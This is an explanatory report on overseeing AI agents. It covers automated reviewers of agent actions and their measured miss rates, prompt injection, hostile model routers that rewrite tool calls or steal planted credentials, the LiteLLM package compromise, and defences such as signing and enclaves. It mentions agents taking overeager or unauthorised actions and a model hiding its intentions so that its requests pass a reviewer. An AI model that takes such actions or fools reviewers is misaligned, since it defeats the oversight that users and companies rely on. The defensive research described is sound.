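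Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

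With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three. Most of the reduction in review comes from the sandbox, which handles 93% of the actions without review by a model.

OpenAI also tested what share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, known as recall. The reviewer refused 90.3% of invented overeager actions. It refused 99.3% of prompt injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the test also included deletions and tampering. OpenAI says most of the extra misses were not very serious. On a harder set of complete runs, the reviewer objected to at least one action in 96.1% of runs. Objecting to any action in a run is easier than catching one particular action.

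In ordinary use, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, so it seldom interrupts anyone. This agreement is weak evidence that the approvals were right, because users approve nearly everything.

According to *Auto-review*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, the reviewer sees tool outputs and the messages that the agent shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to look things up. Anthropic made nearly the opposite choice. OpenAI's reviewer can find out whose job Codex wants to cancel, but hostile text in a tool's output can also reach the reviewer.

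Trębacz and colleagues report that models and hired testers attacking the system misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. The reviewer also never sees harm done inside the sandbox, and it doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make its requests look harmless.

### The outside stress test

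The companies that make these reviewers produced or paid for most of the favourable results, and outside researchers have reported much higher miss rates. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on 128 tasks in which a user asks an agent to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete branches or stored files. The requests were deliberately vague, such as a remark that a stale job "could use attention", and the things the agent was allowed to change were next to similar things it was not allowed to change.

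The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. By the researchers' answer key, 142 were unauthorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of these (81.0%). It also blocked 19.8% of the authorised actions. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% exists because auto mode doesn't send edits to files inside the project to the reviewer. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. The files in these tests recorded the state of live systems, so editing them could do more harm than ordinary coding. The reviewer missed 64 of the 91 actions it did check, or 70.3%.

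Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the tasks. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, where an agent occasionally does something its user plainly didn't want. Ji and colleagues tested only requests near the limit of what the user had authorised, and warn against treating their figure as a miss rate for normal use.

A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a similar product. The reviewers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. The requests were so hard because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the answer key allowed the agent to delete only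 the user's own files, but the request didn't mention whose files they were.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. They repeated the test with the original requests for comparison.

| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Harmless actions blocked, original request | Harmless actions blocked, limits stated |
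|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for Claude Code come from only 24 out-of-scope actions. It missed 13 of them in the first run and 16 in the second, so its decisions also vary between runs. Yang and colleagues had Codex review changes inside its sandbox, although it normally allows such changes without review.

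Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not reliably help, because it still can't check actions against a rule it hasn't been given.

The clerk who made the request knows which suppliers she wants tidied up. Asking her at the start is likely to be more useful than 30 permission prompts later, and her answer gives the automated reviewer a rule to apply.

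### Judging the command or its effects

A reviewer can also miss harm because the text of a command doesn't show what it will do. The same rebuild command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sandbox, reports the changes to a reviewer model, and undoes them if the model rejects them.

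The evaluation of Caper used 102 tasks in which a normal-looking command did hidden damage, each paired with a harmless version that looked identical. Damage occurred in 71.6% of the tasks without any review, 62.7% with Anthropic's auto mode and 7.8% with Caper. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions, while the same reviewer model without Caper's report blocked 61.8% of them. The tests ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, so they don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it.

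Nobody can try out a bank payment and then undo it, but the accounts assistant can show the expected effect of an action, such as the old and new account numbers side by side. People need this information as much as models do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, an approval prompt displayed a command without making its effect clear.

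### When a review is worth its cost

A review prevents some losses and costs something each time. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, c the share of harmful actions that the review catches, L the loss from a harmful action, and k the cost of asking. The review is worth having if

p × c × L > k

The amounts in the table are invented for the accounts assistant, on the assumption that the clerk's time costs 50p a minute and that checking a change of bank details by phone takes 20 minutes.

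| Action | p | L | Expected loss without review (p × L) | k | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200 payment to a known account | 1 in 10,000 | £200 | £0.02 | £0.50 | Impossible |
| £8,000 payment with a matching purchase order | 1 in 5,000 | £8,000 | £1.60 | £0.50 | 31% |
| Change of bank details | 1 in 200 | £40,000 | £200 | £10 | 5% |

Reviewing the £200 payment is not worth a minute of the clerk's time, even if she catches every harmful action. Reviewing the £8,000 payment is worth it if she catches harmful actions as often as Yan's participants did, because each review then saves about 95p. If she does no better than Anthropic's testers, each review saves 22p, which is less than the minute costs. The change of bank details is worth checking at either catch rate.

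If an automated reviewer has already examined an action, a person's check helps only when it catches something the reviewer missed. In the tester study, that happened for six of 1,053 commands, or 0.57%. At that rate, a clerk who merely clicks through a prompt about new bank details prevents £1.14 of expected loss. A phone call to the supplier can prevent more because it provides new evidence. If the automated reviewer catches 89% of false changes, £22 of expected loss remains. A call that exposes nine in ten of the remaining false changes prevents almost £20 of that loss and costs £10.

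False blocks also add to the cost of review. Suppose an automated review costs 1p, wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and each wrong block takes £5 of staff time to sort out. The review then costs about 3p per action in total. With a catch rate of 83%, it prevents an average loss of about £1.33 on the £8,000 payment but less than 2p on the £200 one. For the smallest payments, a few lines of code that compare the invoice with the purchase order are better value than a human or automated reviewer.

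### How many approval points to have

The formula treats each request separately, but every request leaves the reviewer with less attention for the next. Suppose the clerk has ten serious requests a day, with a combined expected loss of £100, and the company adds 50 requests about £200 payments. If her catch rate on the serious ones falls from 17% to 5%, as it did for the testers, the company can expect to lose £12 more on them each day and spend £25 on her extra time, all to prevent at most £1 of loss on the payments.

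*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect with a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. When that number was 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through if the system asked about every action, and 42% got through if it asked about 64% of actions. The result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way, and the exact percentages depend on an invented fatigue curve. None of the studies of real people establishes a safe number of requests per day.

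Too many requests can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Asking for approval less often protects more, if people still read the requests, than asking so often that they get annoyed and approve everything in advance.

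This is a reason to remove some of the approvals in the accounts assistant's decision table. The rule that the clerk must approve every non-standard email to an outsider would probably produce the most requests. The company could write fixed templates for common replies, let an automated reviewer check other routine messages, and send the clerk only the emails that commit the company to something or contain sensitive data.

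Letting users write their own rules can also reduce the number of approval requests, but it may weaken protection. Yan had a third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, mostly because no rule covered five of the actions, which ran automatically. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked less overreach than people who had to approve every action.

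A company can measure whether an approval point works by copying the method of the tester study. It could occasionally add a false request to the clerk's queue, such as a payment to an account that doesn't match the supplier record, and make sure that approving it has no effect. If she approves 18 out of 20 of these false requests, the company should redesign the approval request, send it to someone else or replace her approval with a check in code.

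## Model routers and gateways as points of trust

The clerk and the automated reviewer can only judge the tool call that reaches them. If the accounts assistant uses a router, that call may differ from the one the model wrote, and neither has the original to compare it with.

### What a router sees and can change

A prompt and its reply pass through a router in four steps:

1. The orchestrator opens an encrypted connection to the router and sends the prompt.
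2. The router decrypts the prompt, checks the company's key, chooses a provider and attaches an access key for that provider.
3. It opens a second encrypted connection and sends the prompt to the provider.
4. The reply returns by the same route. The router decrypts it, records the usage for billing and passes it on.

Encryption protects each connection from outsiders but not from the router, which holds the whole exchange in plain text (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Proxy Knows Too Much*). For the accounts assistant, that includes suppliers' emails, invoices and any password that appears in a tool's output. The router cannot reach the bank login as long as only the executor holds it.

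The router can also change the text. On a direct connection, encryption assures the agent that the reply came from the provider. Luo, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) that agents trust a reply just as much when it comes through a router, and run any tool call in a valid format. If the model proposes paying Hartley Print and the router's operator substitutes another account number, the orchestrator receives what looks like an ordinary payment request.

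A model's resistance to prompt injection does not protect against a router or gateway that alters its reply, because the change happens after the model has answered. In one benchmark, changing a single field of the reply misdirected agents on 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection.

Provenance labels can fail in the same way. FIDES gives a model's output the same label as its prompt, so a call that the router's operator wrote would count as trusted if the prompt contained only trusted data. A company that relies on such labels needs either a direct connection to its planning model or a way to verify the replies.

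### Running a gateway or buying access

Routers range from software on a company's own server to anonymous resale businesses.

| Kind of router | Who can read and change the traffic | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway the company runs itself, such as LiteLLM | The company's administrators | A flaw or break-in exposes every key it holds |
| Established outside service, such as OpenRouter | The service's operator | The company has a contract but can't check what happens to its data |
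| Reseller from an online marketplace | The reseller and anyone it buys from | Tampering, theft or a different model from the one advertised |

A request may pass through several routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) repeats an example from a study of routers, in which a developer buys model access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller gets its keys from an aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the company hosting the model. The developer chose only the reseller, but the reseller, the aggregator, OpenRouter and the hosting company can all read everything.

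A contract with a reputable routing service doesn't guarantee how the companies it forwards requests to will handle the data. Kang (2026) writes in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that in November the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several companies that host models, some involving requests sent on the condition that nobody keep the data. OpenRouter then removed 125 connections from the list it offers for such requests.

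### What researchers found in the market

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones in *Your Agent Is Mine*, the study Crosley describes. They ran a coding agent through each router inside a sandbox, executed every tool call that came back and watched for harm. They also planted credentials in the traffic, including keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and monitored whether anyone later used them.

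| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took money with a planted cryptocurrency key | 0 | 1 |

Two of the free routers hid what they were doing. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other altered calls only on projects in certain programming languages, and only when the agent seemed to be running commands without approval. A company that tested either router for an afternoon could easily miss this.

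These counts are minimums for the routers tested, since other routers in the sample may have had triggers that the researchers never set off. The counts are not estimates for routers in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it did not include OpenRouter or services sold to large companies.

An honest router can also pass traffic to a dishonest one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other people's services began sending traffic through them. The decoys handled 440 sessions of OpenAI's Codex and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval.

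A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 paid services offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 responses. The services all had English interfaces and accepted cards or PayPal, so they came from a more conventional part of the market. The requests were also separate and harmless, and would not have triggered tampering that occurs only in long sessions or when an agent has real tools.

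But Wu and colleagues found that seven of the ten cheaper services gave noticeably different answers from the official ones for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the provider did for identical requests, and at least one of them charged for the extra tokens. In the first round of tests, four services returned tool calls although the request had forbidden them.

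A service's answers may differ because it changed the instructions or settings, rather than because it substituted another model. Answers can also match despite a substitution. In a simulation where GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-6 Astra in a quarter of responses, the test flagged the substitution only 4% of the time. Undetected substitution matters for security because models differ greatly in how well they resist planted instructions. A company might test its assistant with one model and then unknowingly run it on a less resistant one.

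### Coding agents behind a hostile router

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) measured how often agents stop a call that a router has altered. The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three programming tasks, inserting one of 400 harmful tool calls into each run. They replayed recorded replies from the model so that any change in the agent's behaviour came from the router.

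None of the agents blocked any of the harmful calls. Automated review did not change this, because the review requests went through the same router. A reviewer that the agent reaches through the router belongs to the router's trust zone, however good its model is. Claude Code's read-only planning mode did not help either, because in these tests it was enforced only by an instruction to the model.

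The study excluded modes in which a person approves each step. Judging by Anthropic's tester study, a person reading the commands would have stopped a few but missed most.

Every harmful call still ran when Claude Code was connected to each of four models in turn, so changing the model made no difference to safety. The share of programming tasks completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, and a user who judged the agent by its finished work might notice nothing.

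### The LiteLLM compromise

A company that runs its own gateway no longer has to trust a reseller, but it still has to trust the gateway's software. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that gives programs one connection to more than a hundred models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), an attacker published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index programmers use to install Python software. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, and PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes.

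The malicious code searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and any secrets in the program's settings, and sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. A gateway is a valuable target because it holds keys for every provider the company uses. If the accounts assistant's executor ran on the same machine, the thief could have taken the bank login too.

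LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner the project used to check its code. The attacker then apparently used stolen credentials to publish to PyPI without going through the project's normal release process. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the incident to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches a malicious package instead of the intended one, but the maintainers' description of the attack doesn't support this.

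Some people installed the bad versions only because another program they used depended on LiteLLM. Users of the official packaged gateway were unaffected because it used fixed versions of its components. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* report that neither the project's own team nor an outside firm, Veria Labs, found signs of compromise in the previous 20 versions.

Pinning the gateway to one version doesn't remove flaws already in it. Crosley describes a flaw that LiteLLM repaired in August 2026, which let any logged-in user make the gateway send its provider keys to an address they chose. The gateway checked requests against a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete and the check missed settings nested inside others. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel had a similar weakness. If an untrusted user had access to a faulty version, the company needs to replace all the keys as well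 as install the fix.

### Checks on the company's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that don't need the provider's help. The first is a policy gate that blocks commands fetching files from unlisted websites or installing unlisted software. The second scores each tool call for suspicious features. The third is a log that records requests and responses, which stops nothing but helps the company work out afterwards what a router saw. Crosley gives the results from the full paper:

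| Type of alteration | Policy gate blocked | Suspicion score flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious command | 100% | 89.0% |
| Malicious software package in place of a real one | 100% | 50.0% |
| Malicious command sent only under certain conditions | Not measured | 50.9% |
| Harmless calls stopped or flagged by mistake | 1.0% | 6.7% |

The gate had a perfect score against less-informed attackers, but every attack got past it when the researchers assumed an attacker who knew its rules.

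Fu and colleagues also got much lower figures for a list of permitted websites and packages, which stopped 31% to 44% of harmful calls. Their attacks included faulty code and other damage that such a list can't catch because it involves no unlisted website or package. A separate reviewer model did somewhat better, stopping 39% to 64%, but only because the researchers connected to it directly rather than through the router. Depending on the reviewer model, 9% to 53% of the calls it blocked were harmless.

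The accounts assistant is easier to protect than a coding agent because its gate compares typed fields with the company's records. If a router's operator changes Hartley Print's account number, the payment no longer matches the supplier record and the gate blocks it, regardless of who made the change. The operator could still cause smaller harm within the rules, such as making the assistant pay a genuine invoice that the clerk had asked it to hold back. A gate on actions also cannot prevent the router from reading the emails and invoices in the prompts.

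### Signatures from the provider

A provider could sign each tool call so the company's software could detect any later change. Email has a similar system, DKIM, which lets a receiving server check that a message came from the sender's domain and that nobody altered it on the way.

Luo and colleagues built such a scheme, called sign-c. Software at the provider signs only the parts of a reply that cause actions, because honest routers often reformat messages and signing the whole reply would cause false alarms. A small program on the user's computer checks the signature before the agent receives the call. If a router removes the signature, the program rejects the reply, because it has a record that replies on this route should be signed. In tests, the scheme rejected every altered reply and no genuine ones, and increased response time by 0.0167%.

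A signature protects only the data it covers. Liu and colleagues propose signing the model's name, the tool, its arguments, the reason the reply ended and a random number from the client, but not the prompt. A router could therefore delete the clerk's warning about a disputed invoice and return a correctly signed answer to the altered prompt. Sign-c addresses this by also signing outgoing requests. *AEX* (2026) proposes linking each reply to the request that produced it. It lets the client choose how strict that link should be, because some companies' own gateways legitimately add instructions or remove private data.

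Signatures alone leave the text readable, although sign-c can also encrypt the message body. Signatures also don't stop the model from making a bad decision. If the Hartley Print email deceives the model, the provider will sign the fraudulent call.

The main obstacle to verifying tool calls is that model providers would have to sign them. In April 2026 Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed tool calls in a way clients could check. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, reports that Anthropic signs blocks of Claude's reasoning so that its own servers can recognise them when a client sends them back. Proving to anyone else that a tool call is genuine would still require further technical standards.

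### Routers in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues propose AEGIS, a router that needs no help from the provider. It uses an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't read or change. The hardware can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the exact program inside.

1. The router's operator publishes the source code of the program that will handle the text. The customer checks the code, builds the program and records its digest.
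2. Before each session, the customer's computer asks the enclave for an attestation and compares the digests.
3. If they match, the computer sends the prompt over a connection whose encryption ends inside the enclave.
4. The program forwards the prompt unchanged to a provider on a fixed list, and returns the reply unchanged.

The operator still handles logins, billing and the choice of provider account, but does so outside the enclave, where the text is never in plaintext. The customer also finds out before sending anything if the enclave is running the wrong program. With signatures, by contrast, the signature comes at the end of the reply, so an agent that acts on the reply as it arrives might run a tool call before receiving the signature.

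AEGIS blocked all four types of attack that Liu and colleagues described. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request. The enclave accounted for 2 of those milliseconds, and the rest came from using a relay at all. A 4 MB request took an extra 183 milliseconds.

An attestation identifies the program but doesn't guarantee that it is safe, so somebody competent has to read the code. Xie and colleagues kept the part that handles the text to 851 lines for this reason. When they planted ten faults in a test version, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, which may let an attacker reconstruct some of the text. The design also depends on the hardware having no exploitable flaw and the provider being honest.

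AEGIS is a prototype. Some commercial gateways already use enclaves, but Xie and colleagues say that customers can check the program only after sending their text. They also say that these gateways run much more code inside the enclave than AEGIS does, including code that rewrites messages. Most companies today can realistically either connect directly to the provider or run their own gateway, with a policy gate behind either one.

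### One connection for every model

A router makes models interchangeable by putting a single component in front of all of them. A company may install one to avoid depending on a model provider, but it then depends on the router. If the router fails, the assistant loses access to every model. Fu and colleagues found that if an attacker controls the router, switching the model behind it does not protect the assistant.

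The company can limit this dependence by keeping a direct connection to at least one provider, with a key stored outside the gateway, and testing that connection regularly. Its automated reviewer should always use a direct connection. The gateway should run on a different machine from the executor.

In many agents, the router's address is a single setting, so a router is technically easy to replace and easy to add without review. An attacker who changed the address could read every prompt and alter every reply. The setting therefore needs at least as much protection as a supplier's bank details, and the agent should not have permission to edit it.

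## Replacing a model without rebuilding the system

A company can often point its assistant at a different model by changing one setting, but the assistant may then work less well or less safely. Replaceability is the degree to which a company can exchange one model for another without rebuilding or re-securing the system. It has three grades:

1. The new model accepts the same requests and answers in a form the orchestrator can read.
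2. It completes the same tasks about as well.
3. It is as safe as the old model in the same system, with the same tools, rules and reviewers.

A shared interface, such as a router that presents every model in the same format, helps only with the first grade. It can make sure a payment request has the right fields, but the model may still pick the wrong invoice.

A company is locked in when it depends on one supplier because switching costs too much. A company whose assistant can call ten models is still locked in if it has tested only one of them and can't afford to test another.

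### Where dependence builds up

| Place | Example in the accounts assistant | What the company can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Instructions that staff reworded until one model stopped confusing similar supplier names | A plain statement of the rules behind the prompt |
| Tool-call formats | Code that expects one provider's way of writing a call | The company's own typed form, with a small translator for each provider |
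| Stored state | Notes about suppliers in the old model's words | The original emails and records |
| Fine-tuning | Extra training of one model on past invoices | The training examples |
| Provider-hosted tools | Web search or run logs on the provider's servers | Tools and logs on the company's own servers |
| Test suites | Tests that compare answers with the old model's wording | Tests that check which payments result |
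| Safety rules | Instructions that guard against the old model's usual mistakes | Rules in the policy gate |

Safety rules are easy to overlook when a company replaces a model, because they seem to apply to any model. Under the safety instruction that Jing tested, GPT-6 Astra took "please execute this" as approval, while Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28.0% of its calls on harmless tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 62.7%. To stop the needless questions, a company using DeepSeek might loosen the instruction, then switch to GPT-6 Astra and find that it hardly ever asks for confirmation.

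Jing's policy gate returns the same decision for the same request whichever model proposed it, so its rules don't need rewriting when the model changes. But different models propose different actions, and Jing has not yet tested the whole system with several models.

### What changes when the model does

Prompts tuned for one model seem to work fairly well on others, though unpredictably. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested transferred system prompts on a task that asks whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% compared with the recipient's usual prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned on chess puzzles helped in 31 of 49 pairings with another model and hurt in 16. The prompt that gave its own model the largest gain made five others perform worse. Both tasks are narrow and involve no tools,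 so these results are weak evidence of how well a prompt would transfer for an agent doing longer work with tools, such as processing a week's invoices.

Stored notes are riskier to carry over to a new model. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, gave two small open-weight models 48 invented histories with 160 questions each. When each model answered from the other's notes instead of its own, accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points for one model and fell by 13.3 for the other. Facts stored in fixed fields, such as a project and its deadline, transferred with almost no change.

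Most of the errors with notes came from facts that the writing model had left out, which no later reader can recover from the notes alone. Rewriting the notes without the original history never restored 90% of the accuracy that the new model reached with fresh notes. Rewriting them with the history reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. The accounts assistant should therefore keep the suppliers' emails so that a new model can write its own notes from them. Those notes are still untrusted, because strangers wrote the emails.

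A new model can also pick up the old one's habits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped models partway through long shopping, travel and search tasks and gave the new model the full record of earlier work. The small Qwen3.5-4B wrote more detailed search queries after receiving the larger Qwen3.5-27B's record, and the larger model mentioned verification less often after receiving the small one's. Performance also changed, even when the two records contained the same successes and failures. The shifts in behavior may explain part of that change.

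When the large model took over from the small one, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full record and 29.9% with a summary. When the small model took over from the large one, it completed 28.6% with the full record and 14.7% with a summary. A company that upgrades its assistant should therefore summarise the old model's work, but one that falls back to a weaker model should pass on the full record.

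Researchers have studied the third grade less. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same role description, memories and rules, then pressured them to break a rule, for example because a manager wanted something done faster. The 5,760 runs used scenarios from 12 regulated fields.

| Model | Promised to comply | Complied under pressure | Change due to the role description and memories |
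|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 94.5% | +1.2 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 93.8% | −0.2 points |

Moving from Gemma to GLM would roughly double the share of decisions that break a rule, from 2.9% to 6.2%. Moving between GLM and DeepSeek made no detectable difference, and the gap between Gemma and DeepSeek was only just larger than expected by chance. Asking a new model whether it will follow the rules is useless, since every model answered yes. The role description and memories clearly helped only Gemma, so a company can't assume that text that helped one model will help the next.

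The models in this study chose from lists of options and had no tools. Agents can differ much more, as Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Trajectory Labs tests of planted instructions.

### Three forced changes

Companies don't always choose when to replace a model. In June 2025 Windsurf, a coding tool that offers a choice of models, lost nearly all its direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet with less than a week's notice. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and he also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

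*Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025), Windsurf's notice to its users, lists the stopgaps. Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that host Claude, discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter, and required free-plan users to supply their own Claude access keys. Paying users got direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, in mid-July. Windsurf met the first grade because it already had working connections to other models, but it still tried to keep Claude, which it had wanted to continue recommending.

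A model's retirement gives more warning. Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions from a company's documents and handles 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, report that such a replacement is needed about every 12 months and affects every product built on the retiring model.

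Eleven candidates passed Verint's checks on cost, privacy and licensing. Verint then ruled out two of OpenAI's open-weight models because they could not reliably produce the XML format the product reads. Another candidate, Qwen3-32B, had the same problem until the team added examples to its prompt. Three candidates were not clearly more accurate than the old model, and one was too slow.

Verint replaced one model with two, using Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for questions that involve files. The old prompt still worked surprisingly well, and for Nova 2 Lite, neither manual rewriting nor automatic tools produced a clearly better one. But this system only answers questions, and the tests did not cover actions or attacks.

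The US defence department's break with Anthropic was larger and slower. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, until early 2026, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the department's classified cloud. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out some uses in mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the department demanded to use the model for "all lawful purposes". In March the department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out.

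In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a person close to Palantir, whose software hosted Claude on secure networks, said that swapping the models was simple. The slow parts were removing each integration, getting security approval for the replacements, and retraining staff. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

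Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, after the six months had run out (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight ones.

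Both men have reasons to describe the move as a success, and neither gave test results. Kahn said that the department had used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent and had not connected it to anything that could act in the real world. Replacing the model in an agent that pays bills requires more checks than replacing one used that way.

### Replacing the accounts assistant's model

Suppose the provider announces that it will retire the assistant's model in six months. The company can replace it in five steps.

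1. **Write an adapter.** This small program translates between the company's typed forms and the new provider's format. It rejects any call with a missing or unknown field instead of guessing what the model meant.

2. **Replay recorded tasks.** The company runs the new model on several hundred past tasks, with simulated tools in place of the real mailbox and bank. The set should include the fraudulent Hartley Print email, a Hartley Printing Supplies invoice, and a payment whose confirmation never arrives. Staff compare the proposed actions with the correct ones and count how many would need a person's approval. They run each task several times, because Jing's models often gave different answers to the same case.

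3. **Run the new model without effect.** For a few weeks, both models receive the clerk's real requests, but only the old model's calls reach the executor. The clerk looks at the cases where the two disagree. The comparison is imperfect because once the new model proposes a different step, the company has to simulate everything that would have followed. The new provider also sees real emails, so the company has to approve that use of its data first.

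4. **Release it for limited work.** The new model starts with a few long-standing suppliers and payments under £500, all with the clerk's approval. It takes only new tasks, while the old model finishes those it has begun.

5. **Keep a way back.** The company saves the old prompt, adapter and notes together, and decides in advance what would trigger a return, such as one payment proposed to the wrong supplier. Going back does not recover money already sent. Both models must use the same record of approvals and payment references, or each may pay the same invoice.

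Even a long test leaves a lot of uncertainty about a model's error rate. If the new model proposes no wrong payments in 400 independent tasks, the rate could still be as high as about 0.75% (3/400) at the 95% confidence level. At 100 invoices a week, that would be roughly three wrong proposals a month. The policy gate and the limits on early payments therefore matter more than a perfect test score.

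In a case like Windsurf's, the old model may be gone within days, so there is nothing to run alongside the new one or switch back to. The clerk then has to pay urgent invoices by hand until the new model has passed the recorded tasks.

### Which approvals to reconsider

An approval for one exact payment remains valid after the model is replaced, because it doesn't depend on which model proposed the payment. Permissions granted because of the old model's track record need a new decision, as Zeltser recommends after any significant change of model.

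| Existing arrangement | What to do when the model changes |
|---|---|
| Match every payee to the supplier record | Keep, and repeat the gate's tests |
| Phone the supplier about new bank details | Keep |
| Pay up to £500 at 4 p.m. unless someone cancels | Require the clerk's approval until the new model has its own record |
| Clerk approves a daily batch | Keep, but show her the new model's typical mistakes and test her with harmless false requests |
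| Automated reviewer checks routine emails | Measure its misses and false blocks again on the new model's actions |
| Old model's provider may receive supplier emails | Make a separate decision for the new provider |

Replacing the model may also change how many approvals the system needs, so a new model that is just as accurate could still wear out the person giving them. The label-based agent Prudentia, for example, needed more than three times as many human decisions with GPT-4o as with GPT-5.

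If the reviewer comes from the same provider as the assistant, a sudden loss of access to that provider removes both. The company then has to send the reviewer's work to the clerk or stop sending those emails until it has tested another reviewer.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model is one anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot withdraw a copy the company already has. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of model capability.

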